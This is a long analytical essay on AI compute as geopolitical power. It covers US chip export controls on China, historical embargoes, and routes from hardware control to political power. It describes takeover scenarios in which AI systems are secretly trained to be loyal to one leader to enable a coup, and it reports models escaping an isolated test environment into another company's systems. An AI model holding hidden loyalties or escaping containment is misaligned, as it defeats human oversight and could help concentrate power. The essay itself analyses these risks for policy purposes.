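A six-month delay in compute would cause a shorter delay in capability. If China's compute doubles every nine months, as chipmakers' output has, a six-month delay leaves it with about 63% of the compute it would have had. At the growth rate *Meek Models* assumes for the frontier, a developer with that much compute is about two months behind. Distillation would shorten the capability delay further, as ChinaTalk also expects.

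The number of AI systems that Chinese companies can run at once would still fall by the full amount. In an economy that depended on artificial workers, that drop could matter much more than a two-month lag in model quality.

Chinese companies behave as though they are short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, citing ABC News, reports that several Chinese developers are lengthening the interval between releases from six months to a year or more. Companies have also applied for another 1.12 million chips, which they wouldn't have done if they had plenty. These applications are better evidence than the executives' statements, because executives have a reason to complain about restrictions even if the harm is small.

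### Whether a shortage has helped China

Villasenor argues that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more efficient, and DeepSeek's history fits this quite well. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and published methods that others copied. IAPS replies that companies don't sell their chips to gain an advantage, but DePue's findings are a more specific answer. They suggest that DeepSeek, the usual example of a company that benefited from scarcity, had moved to Blackwell chips by its next main generation of models. If clever methods could fully replace better chips, DeepSeek would have had no reason to take the legal and political risk.

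Part of Villasenor's argument still holds. A chip shortage could direct researchers towards methods that need less compute, and these methods would remain useful after the shortage ended. The controls would then be less effective than a simple count of chips suggests. But the shortage would not leave China better off than having more chips, unless developers with more chips would never have found the same methods.

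Huang and his allies object that the controls give the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei, which can use the revenue to catch up. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right. Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia have a strong reason to make domestic chips work. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips, and DePue found no sign that it was trained on Nvidia chips.

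The year in which the United States allowed H200 sales is the closest test of Huang's argument. If American controls were the main obstacle, Chinese demand should have revived once Washington relaxed them. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted the chips, but the Chinese government held back imports to protect its own industry, so relaxing the controls was not enough to win the market back. Huang could reply that Beijing became so determined to replace American chips only because of the earlier controls. This is plausible, but the sales figures cannot show whether China would have pursued self-sufficiency as hard without those controls.

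The two objections are also in tension. If the controls helped Chinese AI on balance, Huawei's chip business would have grown without holding back China's AI developers. If domestic chips are still worse or scarcer than Nvidia's, developers who have to use them are held back now for a benefit that may come years later. The controls could slow Chinese AI for several years and strengthen Chinese chipmaking for longer. Whether they were worthwhile would then depend on how important those few years turned out to be.

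### Compute and danger

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object instead that US policy has confused the compute used to build an AI system with the harm the system can do. The controls were supposed to slow China's military modernisation, but many military uses of AI need little compute. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Someone in China has assembled images for training a program to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Neither project would come near a limit on frontier training.

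These examples show convincingly that denying an army advanced chips doesn't deny it useful AI weapons. They are weaker evidence about the kind of power that requires being far ahead. Recognising a ship is a bounded task, but cyberattacks and AI research can keep benefiting from more compute. A defender of the controls could accept Gupta and Reddie's examples and still want to limit the compute available for cyberattacks and AI research.

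Gupta and Reddie's second complaint is that the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Without a definition, nobody had to show that selling the H200 would be safe, and officials could treat the limit as something to bargain over. This seems right about the H200 decision, since the government agreed to let China buy chips it had previously called a security risk, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Gupta and Reddie propose judging AI systems, including small specialised ones, by what they can do in regularly updated tests. That would measure danger better, but a government can stop a crate of servers at a border more easily than a finished model, so tests couldn't simply replace controls on chips.

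### What the comparison can't show

The effect of the controls is the difference between how far behind China is and how far behind it would have been without them. Only the first can be observed, and only imprecisely. Suppose Chinese models trail by four months. If they would have trailed by four months without the controls, the controls had no effect. If they would have drawn level by now, the controls account for the whole lag, and if they would have taken the lead, the effect is larger than four months.

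The controls are not the only thing that affects the lag. American companies have raised more money, so they would probably have had more compute even without the controls. The Chinese government has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell, which makes it hard to say how much of the shortage American policy caused. Developers also stockpiled chips ahead of new rules, which makes a control look weak at first.

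A natural experiment also works best when the two groups don't affect each other. Chinese developers learn from American models, papers and products, and American developers learn from Chinese open-weight models. If the leading American developers had also been short of compute, Chinese developers would have had less to copy. The short lag shows that a country with less compute can follow closely behind one with more, but not that it could have got there on its own.

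Comparing Chinese developers with each other might be more informative. Four of them seem to have moved to Blackwell during 2026, while the newest readable models from five others still matched Hopper. If the four that switched then improved faster than the other five, that would be some evidence that better chips helped. But the companies that got Blackwell may also have had more money or better researchers. A developer may also have used Blackwell for experiments or to serve customers without leaving a trace in its published weights.

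The November rule could provide a cleaner test. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, and up to a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for frontier training depends on the outcome. But even if BIS enforced the rule strictly, an effect of about two months would be hard to detect in model quality, because the measured lag already varies by several months between tests. The effect should appear sooner in what Chinese companies charge for AI services, how strictly they limit customers' use, and how often they release new models.

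## Oil, steel and rare earths as comparisons

The American chip controls are only four years old, too recent to show whether a country can find a lasting way around them, but older embargoes have ended. IAPS compares compute with oil and steelmaking capacity. Its main example is the Second World War, in which oil gave the Allies major advantages over Germany and Japan. It adds that advanced chip production is even more concentrated than oil production was.

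These cases are useful mainly for showing how long buyers held out, what they did in the meantime, and why. A handful of cases can't show how often this kind of pressure works, especially since people remember the embargoes that ended in a war or a price shock, while a threat that succeeded before anyone carried it out may have left little record.

### Japan, 1941

In 1941 the United States produced more than 60% of the world's oil and supplied about 80% of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. Washington had hesitated to use this power and wanted to gain time because its military advisers thought the country was unprepared for war in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once, according to a U.S. State Department account.

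When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. His export order of 1 August was narrower than its reputation suggests. United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported that the order banned exports of motor fuel, aviation oil and the raw stocks for making them, but only limited other petroleum products to pre-war quantities. Together, the order and the freeze became what the magazine Financial History (2020) calls a de facto embargo.

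Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the United States would restore supplies only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders found these terms unacceptable. Their programme to make liquid fuel from coal had failed, but the Dutch East Indies had oil fields within reach. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, less than five months after the freeze, and seized the oil fields soon afterwards.

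The embargo was a disaster as a way of changing Japan's policy. It made more sense as a way of weakening an enemy before a war that was coming anyway, which is how the defence analyst Jeffrey Record, quoted by the Star-Advertiser, interprets it. IAPS is right that control of oil helped the Allies win, but winning took almost four years of fighting.

Germany had found a substitute for imported nitrates in the previous war. It needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) describes how a British blockade cut Germany off from that supply. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and factories using their process kept the army supplied with explosives until 1918.

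### The Arab embargo, 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel. The cuts removed only about 7% of the world's supply, but the official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974.

The producers couldn't confine the shortage to the countries they had targeted. Oil companies sent the Americans and the Dutch oil from elsewhere, and everyone paid more. Japan and the European Community issued statements closer to the Arab position. Israel agreed to pull back a short distance from the Suez Canal, but when the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967.

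Importers then spent a decade making themselves harder to threaten. They founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. The United States set fuel-economy standards for cars, France built nuclear power stations, and oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea. A second price shock in 1979 spurred all these efforts on. By 1985 OPEC, the exporters' cartel, produced under a third of the world's oil, down from about half, and the price collapsed the following year.

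The exporters therefore earned a lot of money for about twelve years but won only modest political concessions. Someone who controlled compute could be in the same position, earning a high income from customers who were all trying to end their dependence.

### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, electronics and catalysts. China produced 97% of the world's rare-earth oxides in 2009, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of China’s Rare Earth Policy*. In 2010, China's export quotas cut supply to the rest of the world by 40%. That September, shipments to Japan reportedly stopped after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands. FPRI's *Digging Deeper* (2019) argues that China probably had motives for the quotas that predated this dispute, such as getting foreign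 smelting firms to move to China.

Japan released the captain within days of the reports, though China was pressing it in other ways too. The longer-term effects were less favourable to China. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and relaxed the restrictions. Meanwhile, companies outside China patented many more ways to use less of the metals or none at all. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and others announced such efforts as early as 2010.

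Alfaro and colleagues also compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with others in the same country. Outside China, annual export growth rose by an extra 0.35 percentage points after 2010 in an industry whose sensitivity to the shortage was one standard deviation above average. Over eight years this adds up to about 3% more exports, a small gain when the restrictions should have caused a loss. In their trade model, other countries lose considerably if technology stays fixed but hardly at all if firms can innovate. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and industries that use rare earths may have been growing for other reasons, such as demand for electric cars.

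Human Progress is too optimistic in citing China's 2010 export restrictions as proof that markets quickly neutralise this kind of coercion. Buyers learned to use less, but they didn't build much of a replacement industry. China still has about 60% of rare-earth mining and 90% of processing, so it was able to restrict exports again. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by limiting exports of several rare earths and of the magnets made from them.

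This time China got results in months. A shortage of magnets stopped a Ford plant in Chicago for a week in May. In July, Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so magnets may not have been the only reason. That autumn China suspended its newest restrictions for a year, while the United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

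The episode shows that counting only chips can mislead, because a country that dominates one input has less power over a rival that dominates another. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Shift Signals ‘Reverse Constrainment’* describes Washington's control of technology and Beijing's control of materials as two forms of the same coercion. Wang, Cook and Teixeira note in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that China had responded to an earlier round of American chip controls by restricting minerals.

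### What a cut-off does to chips

Compute shares some features with each of these goods:

| | Oil | Rare earths | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers store it? | Yes, in bulk | Yes, easily, as amounts are small | They can store chips, but not unused hours |
| Does it lose value? | Hardly | Hardly | Chips lose perhaps 30% a year |
| Mined or made? | Mined and refined | Mined, with difficult processing | Made |
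| How long does a substitute take? | About a decade after 1973 | A few years to use less; processing still mostly in China after 15 | Unknown; China is still short after four years |
| What does a cut-off stop? | Existing use, once stocks run out | New production | Growth for owners, existing use for renters |

The last row matters most. A country with two years of oil and no imports would run out after two years, while one that owned its chips and could buy no more would still have most of its computing capacity, though a shrinking share of the world's total.

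A chip embargo therefore works slowly against those who already own chips, which gives them time to adapt. Renters are more like Japan during the 1941 oil embargo, but without its two-year reserve, because a cloud company can disconnect them in minutes. Chinese developers that rent compute in Malaysia are much more exposed than those that own chips in China, even if both use the same amount of compute.

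A chip embargo could provoke a war even if it took effect slowly. Japan went to war while it still had fuel because its leaders expected to be weaker later. A government that believed compute would soon decide who ruled whom might reason the same way as its share of compute fell. The stronger the case that compute is decisive, the more dangerous it is to deny it to a nuclear-armed rival. But conquest would be less tempting than it was for Japan, which could pump oil from captured fields. An army that captured TSMC's factories would still need foreign machines, parts and materials to keep them running.

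Making a substitute for chips is probably harder than finding more of a mineral. Ding and Dafoe note that uranium seemed scarce early in the nuclear age until prospectors found it in many countries. Aircraft engines are a closer parallel to chips, since Chinese firms still trail the leading producers despite government support. According to research on stealth fighters that Ding and Dafoe also cite, much of the knowledge needed to build them is spread through whole organisations, so stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers wouldn't be enough.

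A good can lose its strategic value while remaining essential. Ding and Dafoe, for example, classify steel since the 1990s as important but not strategic. They rate how strategic a good is by multiplying three factors: its importance, the benefits or risks that firms and armed services fail to take into account by themselves, and how far these favour one nation over its rivals. If any factor is close to zero, so is the result. The IAPS comparison with steel capacity may well be right about the present, but chips could also lose their strategic value if enough countries learned to make them.

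Using less is also a weaker defence against a shortage of compute than it was against a shortage of rare earths. An electric motor needs a limited amount of magnet material, and a car whose motor is designed to use less of it is as good as any other. AI developers that need less compute for each model use the compute they save to do more, so they remain short of chips.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

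The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the work on strategic assets, doubts that controlling a key industry makes a country powerful. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most of the economy. He argues that the country that adopts such a technology most widely across its economy gets ahead, whether or not it invented the technology or dominates the industry that makes it.

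*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, covers his evidence. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became more productive by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, yet computers spread faster through American businesses. According to a New Yorker article quoted by Princeton University Press, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

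Ding argues that a country's gains from a new technology are limited by how many people can put it to use. A textile mill or a hospital gets little from the technology until someone adapts it, so a country needs a broad base of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors, and the gains take decades to arrive. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and that US policymakers worry too much about cutting-edge innovations leaking out.

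Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose. David Kang argues instead that Japan's population was too small for it ever to overtake the United States. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, since its total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%. That seems a fair answer to the claim that Japan was never a contender, but with so few cases it is hard to rule out population size as part of the reason it fell short.

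Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important question for compute, which is whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, so that self-replication drives its spread. Ding's reply doesn't address this. If AI systems could adapt themselves to each mill and hospital, the shortage of engineers that slowed the spread of electricity and computers would matter much less. A country could then spread AI about as fast as it could add chips, and Ding's distinction between leading an industry and using its products would partly disappear, because both would rely on chips to do the work.

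AI systems can't yet do all of this, and adoption takes more than engineers. Hospitals have to change their procedures, and regulators have to approve. Until machines can handle most of the adapting, Ding's history is a good reason to expect that a country with fewer chips but better adoption could do well.

Even then, compute matters under his theory, because running AI throughout an economy requires a lot of inference, just as electrifying one required power stations. But the theory implies that the total compute available to ordinary firms matters more than having the best model.

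None of the three embargoes gave anyone a decisive advantage, but the suppliers gained something from each. Japan refused America's terms and fought, but as a weaker enemy. Oil importers waited and adapted, while exporters enjoyed a decade of high income. In 2025 Washington bargained with controls of its own, and China won a few concessions on trade. These cases support the modest claim that controlling compute is useful, especially in the first months and against those who depend on renting it.

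But in every case the target kept the people who could look for alternatives. German chemists could still work without Chilean nitrates, and Toyota's engineers could still work without rare earths. If AI did most research, a country cut off from compute would lose some of the research capacity it needed to replace that compute, so these cases would be a poor guide to how soon it could recover.

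## From control of hardware to political power

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives people some power over their governments. If machines replaced people in all of these roles, rulers might need the support of very few people. Most political arguments about compute start from that possibility, but chip ownership matters much more to some of these arguments than to others.

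### Rulers who no longer need their people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare an automated economy to a country that lives off its oil. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. Governments and companies then get their income from AI and its inputs instead of from people's work.
3. They no longer gain by educating people, employing them or keeping them healthy.
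4. Surveillance and autonomous weapons let them put down any revolt.
5. Unless strong institutions prevent it, most people lose both their income and their political influence.

Compute enters the argument at the second step. Drago and Laine expect compute, land, energy and robots to stay valuable because powerful people would still need them for their own goals. A government could also tax a few hundred large data centres more easily than millions of workers, much as it can collect oil revenue from a few wells and ports. But the argument works equally well if most of the income comes from land or robots, and it doesn't require one owner to hold most of the chips. The fourth step depends on who commands the police and the army.

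Drago and Laine suggest looking at government accounts to see whether this is happening. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other governments came to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies as these two get from oil, they would depend much less on what their citizens earn.

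The history of oil states gives mixed evidence about what governments would do next. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolt, as Oman's did. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

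Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance would remove rulers' fear of revolt, which helped Omanis, and that rulers can take back what they concede. This seems right about autocracies but less convincing about established democracies, since they also cite a study in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil mostly avoided the damage. But no oil state has managed without human soldiers and officials, so even the worst of them may be too mild a comparison.

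They also describe how the cost of weapons affected who ruled in the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron was common enough to arm large infantry armies, and power spread to more people. Whether compute concentrates power as bronze did depends on how much of it an effective weapon needs. The small computers that Ukraine's army uses for targeting are more like iron. Running millions of AI systems to plan a campaign or search for software flaws would be more like bronze, because few could afford it.

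### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think economies and governments serve people's interests because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and because neither can function without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most of them have money to spend because employers need their work. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, so a government has to avoid antagonising the population they come from.

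If machines replaced people in these roles, both kinds of influence would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors, and states that did so would fall behind their rivals. The winning companies could then use their wealth to change the law in their favour. Elections might continue, but officials would depend on AI systems to write and explain the laws.

Compute has a smaller role here. It lets companies add AI workers quickly, and in the extreme version data centre operators also outbid people for land and energy, so many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. But competition drives the process, so it could happen even if thousands of companies and every country owned chips. Breaking up the largest owners might speed it up, since a few owners could agree to slow down more easily than many could.

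This argument is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society that didn't need people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. This is a large assumption for compute, because the chip supply chain needs specialists in several countries, and customers who can pay, until machines can run all of it. Mass unemployment or unrest could interrupt the supply of chips before machines could replace the people who make them. Workers in the last jobs that machines couldn't do would also have a great deal of bargaining power, though it might be brief.

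### Seizing a state

A small group might also take power suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could happen even in an established democracy:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.
2. One person or a small group gains command of such systems.
3. The systems do work for which plotters now need human accomplices, who might refuse or expose them.
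4. The group takes control before anyone else can respond.
5. AI soldiers and workers keep it in power, so strikes and civil disobedience have little effect.

Compute determines how many AI systems the group would have. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, which would perform about 10^23 operations a second in practice. OpenAI would reach that total if its compute slightly more than doubled every year from 2025, which is slower than the world's stock has been growing. Dividing 10^23 by estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second gives between a million and 10 billion AI copies, if AI achieves as much per operation as a brain does. The highest brain estimate that Restrepo uses gives 100,000.

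An AI system that never rests works nearly five times as many hours as an American employee. At the low estimate, a million copies would therefore do the work of about 5 million people, a quarter of the roughly 20 million who work in research and development worldwide. At the high estimate, ten billion copies would do about 2,500 times as much work as all those researchers. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, partly because AI would find ways to use compute more efficiently.

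Chips matter less for the second step, because a leader could gain command of AI systems in several ways without owning chips. A president could use the authority of the office to insist that military robots obey him. The head of an AI company could have its systems secretly train their successors to be loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to the next until the army bought one. He would need control over training, but he could do it on rented chips. Compute is most relevant to a third possibility, in which developing advanced AI becomes so expensive that only one company or government can do it, and nobody else has comparable systems.

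The short lag between the leading AI models and their competitors is not much protection against a coup, because plotters wouldn't need a lead that lasted for years. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as these could stop other forces from intervening. A developer a few months ahead might therefore have enough time to seize power, if nobody could reverse the result.

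These scenarios all require AI far more capable than today's. The dangers from openly or secretly loyal systems also depend on governments and armies deploying them widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. Controlling the hardware also does not guarantee control of the AI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

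### A government switches off a model

A common objection to fears about AI companies is that governments can regulate them or seize their data centres. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could act.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The Miami Herald reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or its more restricted model, Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic.

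An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards. He also said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had been shown revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. Anthropic still disabled the two models for every customer that night, because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

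*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to the developer. Neither the company that had trained the models nor the companies that owned the chips could keep the models available. The government didn't own the models or the chips, but it could threaten criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had resisted an informal request, but it obeyed the formal order within hours.

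The government's legal authority was less certain than its practical power. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's questions probably doesn't count as releasing a model, since the user never sees its weights. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the rules generally don't count the mere possibility of access as a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised similar objections.

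Very few people seem to have made the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress other agencies hadn't reviewed it and weren't legally required to.

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but the government won concessions from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, after the company promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then withdrew all the June controls. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

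### Who held the power in other cases

The other recent disputes described so far also had different winners:

| Case | Who had the chips | Who wanted them | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of 100,000 chips, cancelled in November 2026 | Oracle | Tencent | Oracle, after US officials raised concerns |
| Imports of H200 chips during 2026 | Nvidia | Chinese companies | The Chinese government, which held back many of them |
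| Request for more computing capacity | Meta | Anthropic | Meta |
| Colossus 1, leased since May 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic | Both agreed; SpaceX can end the lease at 90 days' notice |

In these cases, chip owners decided the outcome only when governments chose not to intervene. The sample is small and unrepresentative. An export order quickly becomes public, but when a cloud company refuses a customer or offers it worse terms, few people outside the two companies will hear about it.

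Woodward and Rogoyski cite the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who point out that whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it, as well as cut someone off. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A government that obtained such records from a widely used AI service could learn what foreign companies and officials were working on, so it might prefer to keep the service running.

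### Seizure, attack and coalitions

The June order is reassuring for people who fear that AI companies will become too powerful for governments to control, but not for people who fear their own government. A state that could seize every data centre would be better placed to replace its soldiers and officials, as Drago and Laine describe. Anthropic obeyed because American courts and police could enforce the penalties, so an order might have no effect on a company that had secretly gained control of the systems the police and army relied on.

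A foreign government could attack the hardware instead. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare data centres to airfields because both are fixed targets, and they cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example. They add that an adversary could also try to take away electricity, water or skilled staff. The attacker needs weapons but no chips of its own, so the owner of the compute may be the weaker side in such a conflict.

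An attacker could use this threat to stop a rival from dominating it, but compute is spread over so many sites that destroying a few dozen might not be enough. Developers can also keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere and restart the model on surviving machines. If the data centres belonged to a nuclear power, attacking them could start a nuclear war. The threat also wouldn't help citizens whose own government was using AI against them, unless another country was willing to fight on their behalf.

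Contracts give some protection, because most large AI developers rent their chips. A chip owner that wanted all its compute for a bid for power would have to break its leases, and its customers would notice. They could sue, but the owner could disconnect them immediately, and a court might take months to rule. Contracts offer even less protection against the state. Woodward and Rogoyski note that after the June order, customers usually had no claim against Anthropic, because the law had required it to withdraw the models.

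Weaker countries can also join together. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation, which the United States could once deny to everyone else. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. The United States and China have about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI, so all other countries together have roughly a tenth. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, about as much as an entire navigation system might.

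However, a coalition that includes the countries that make the chips has more power than its share of compute suggests. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could stop a leading country from adding much new compute, but its existing chips would keep running, so they would need to act early. A coup would be an obvious reason to act, but it might happen too quickly for them to respond. During the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, these countries would have plenty of time, but there might never be a single event alarming enough to unite them.

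### National data centres

Many governments have responded to this dependence by building data centres at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of these projects from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. About 70% involve at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The think tank concludes that such projects mostly replace dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on another part of the American supply chain.

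The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, reportedly investing about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. It also has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, so hosting many chips has not left it free to choose its partners.

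A country that hosts a foreign company's chips can tax the site, cut its electricity or send in the police. These powers are better for stopping the machines than for using them, because the foreign owner controls the software and can refuse to supply replacement parts. The developer's home government can also order it to withdraw the model, wherever the chips are. Fable would have become unavailable in June even if every server running it had been in France. The French president warned afterwards that European governments couldn't rely on models that someone might switch off overnight.

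Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think smaller countries should aim to run AI independently instead of trying to train frontier models. They estimate that running open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a government has both the chips and the weights, nobody abroad can easily switch the system off.

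The fallback would be useful but clearly worse for some tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried leading models on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into completely. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, while the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded once. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them. A country also can't count on new open models, since their developers could stop publishing them or a government could restrict them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping copies of the weights.

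### Taxes, shares and public compute

A data centre controlled by the national government does not protect citizens from that government. The proposals for sharing the benefits of compute within a country have the same weakness to different degrees.

A tax on compute could pay for a basic income for everyone. Drago and Laine object that a country taxing its AI industry for this purpose could fall behind countries that didn't. Existing data centres can't move, so a government could raise a lot of money from them at first, but the owners could put replacement chips in countries with lower taxes. Owners would have less reason to do this if countries agreed on a tax, and some places have much cheaper power or faster permits, which would also encourage owners to stay. Even a well-designed tax would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

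Giving citizens shares in the companies or data centres would be somewhat safer, because a government would have to confiscate property instead of just cutting a benefit. Norway's oil fund shows that a country can save income from a scarce resource for its whole population, but the state owns the fund, so Norwegians rely on their democracy to keep it run for their benefit. Individual shares would still depend on courts to enforce them. Either arrangement would entitle people to income, which is different from being able to decide what the machines do.

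Drago and Laine want to go further and give individuals AI systems that work directly for them. This would address the lack of control better than a payment would. But a person with one AI assistant might have little influence against an organisation running a million, so each person's influence would depend partly on how much compute their assistant had. If the assistant ran in somebody else's data centre, the data centre's owner could also switch it off.

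Public compute, meaning chips that the state owns and lets others use, could reduce companies' power over researchers and smaller firms. Its effect on the risk of a coup would depend on who controlled it. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. They prefer that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems and that the army buy its AI from more than one supplier. They also recommend rules to stop any one person from directing enough military AI to seize power, and regular audits for secret loyalties.

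These audits could need a lot of compute. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors with weaker AI than the developer's would fail to find a hidden loyalty. A legislature could reserve some public compute for auditors, courts and its own investigators, and keep it in buildings that the head of government doesn't control. That would probably do more to prevent a coup than giving the same chips to a ministry, even though the state's total share of compute would be the same.

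The timing of these measures could matter as much as their design. If Drago and Laine are right, people's bargaining power will shrink as machines replace them, so a tax or a share of ownership will be easier to win while employers and armies still need people. Norway's experience supports this, since it had democratic institutions before it had oil money. But voters may not see the need until many of them have lost their jobs, and by then they may have less power to demand such measures.
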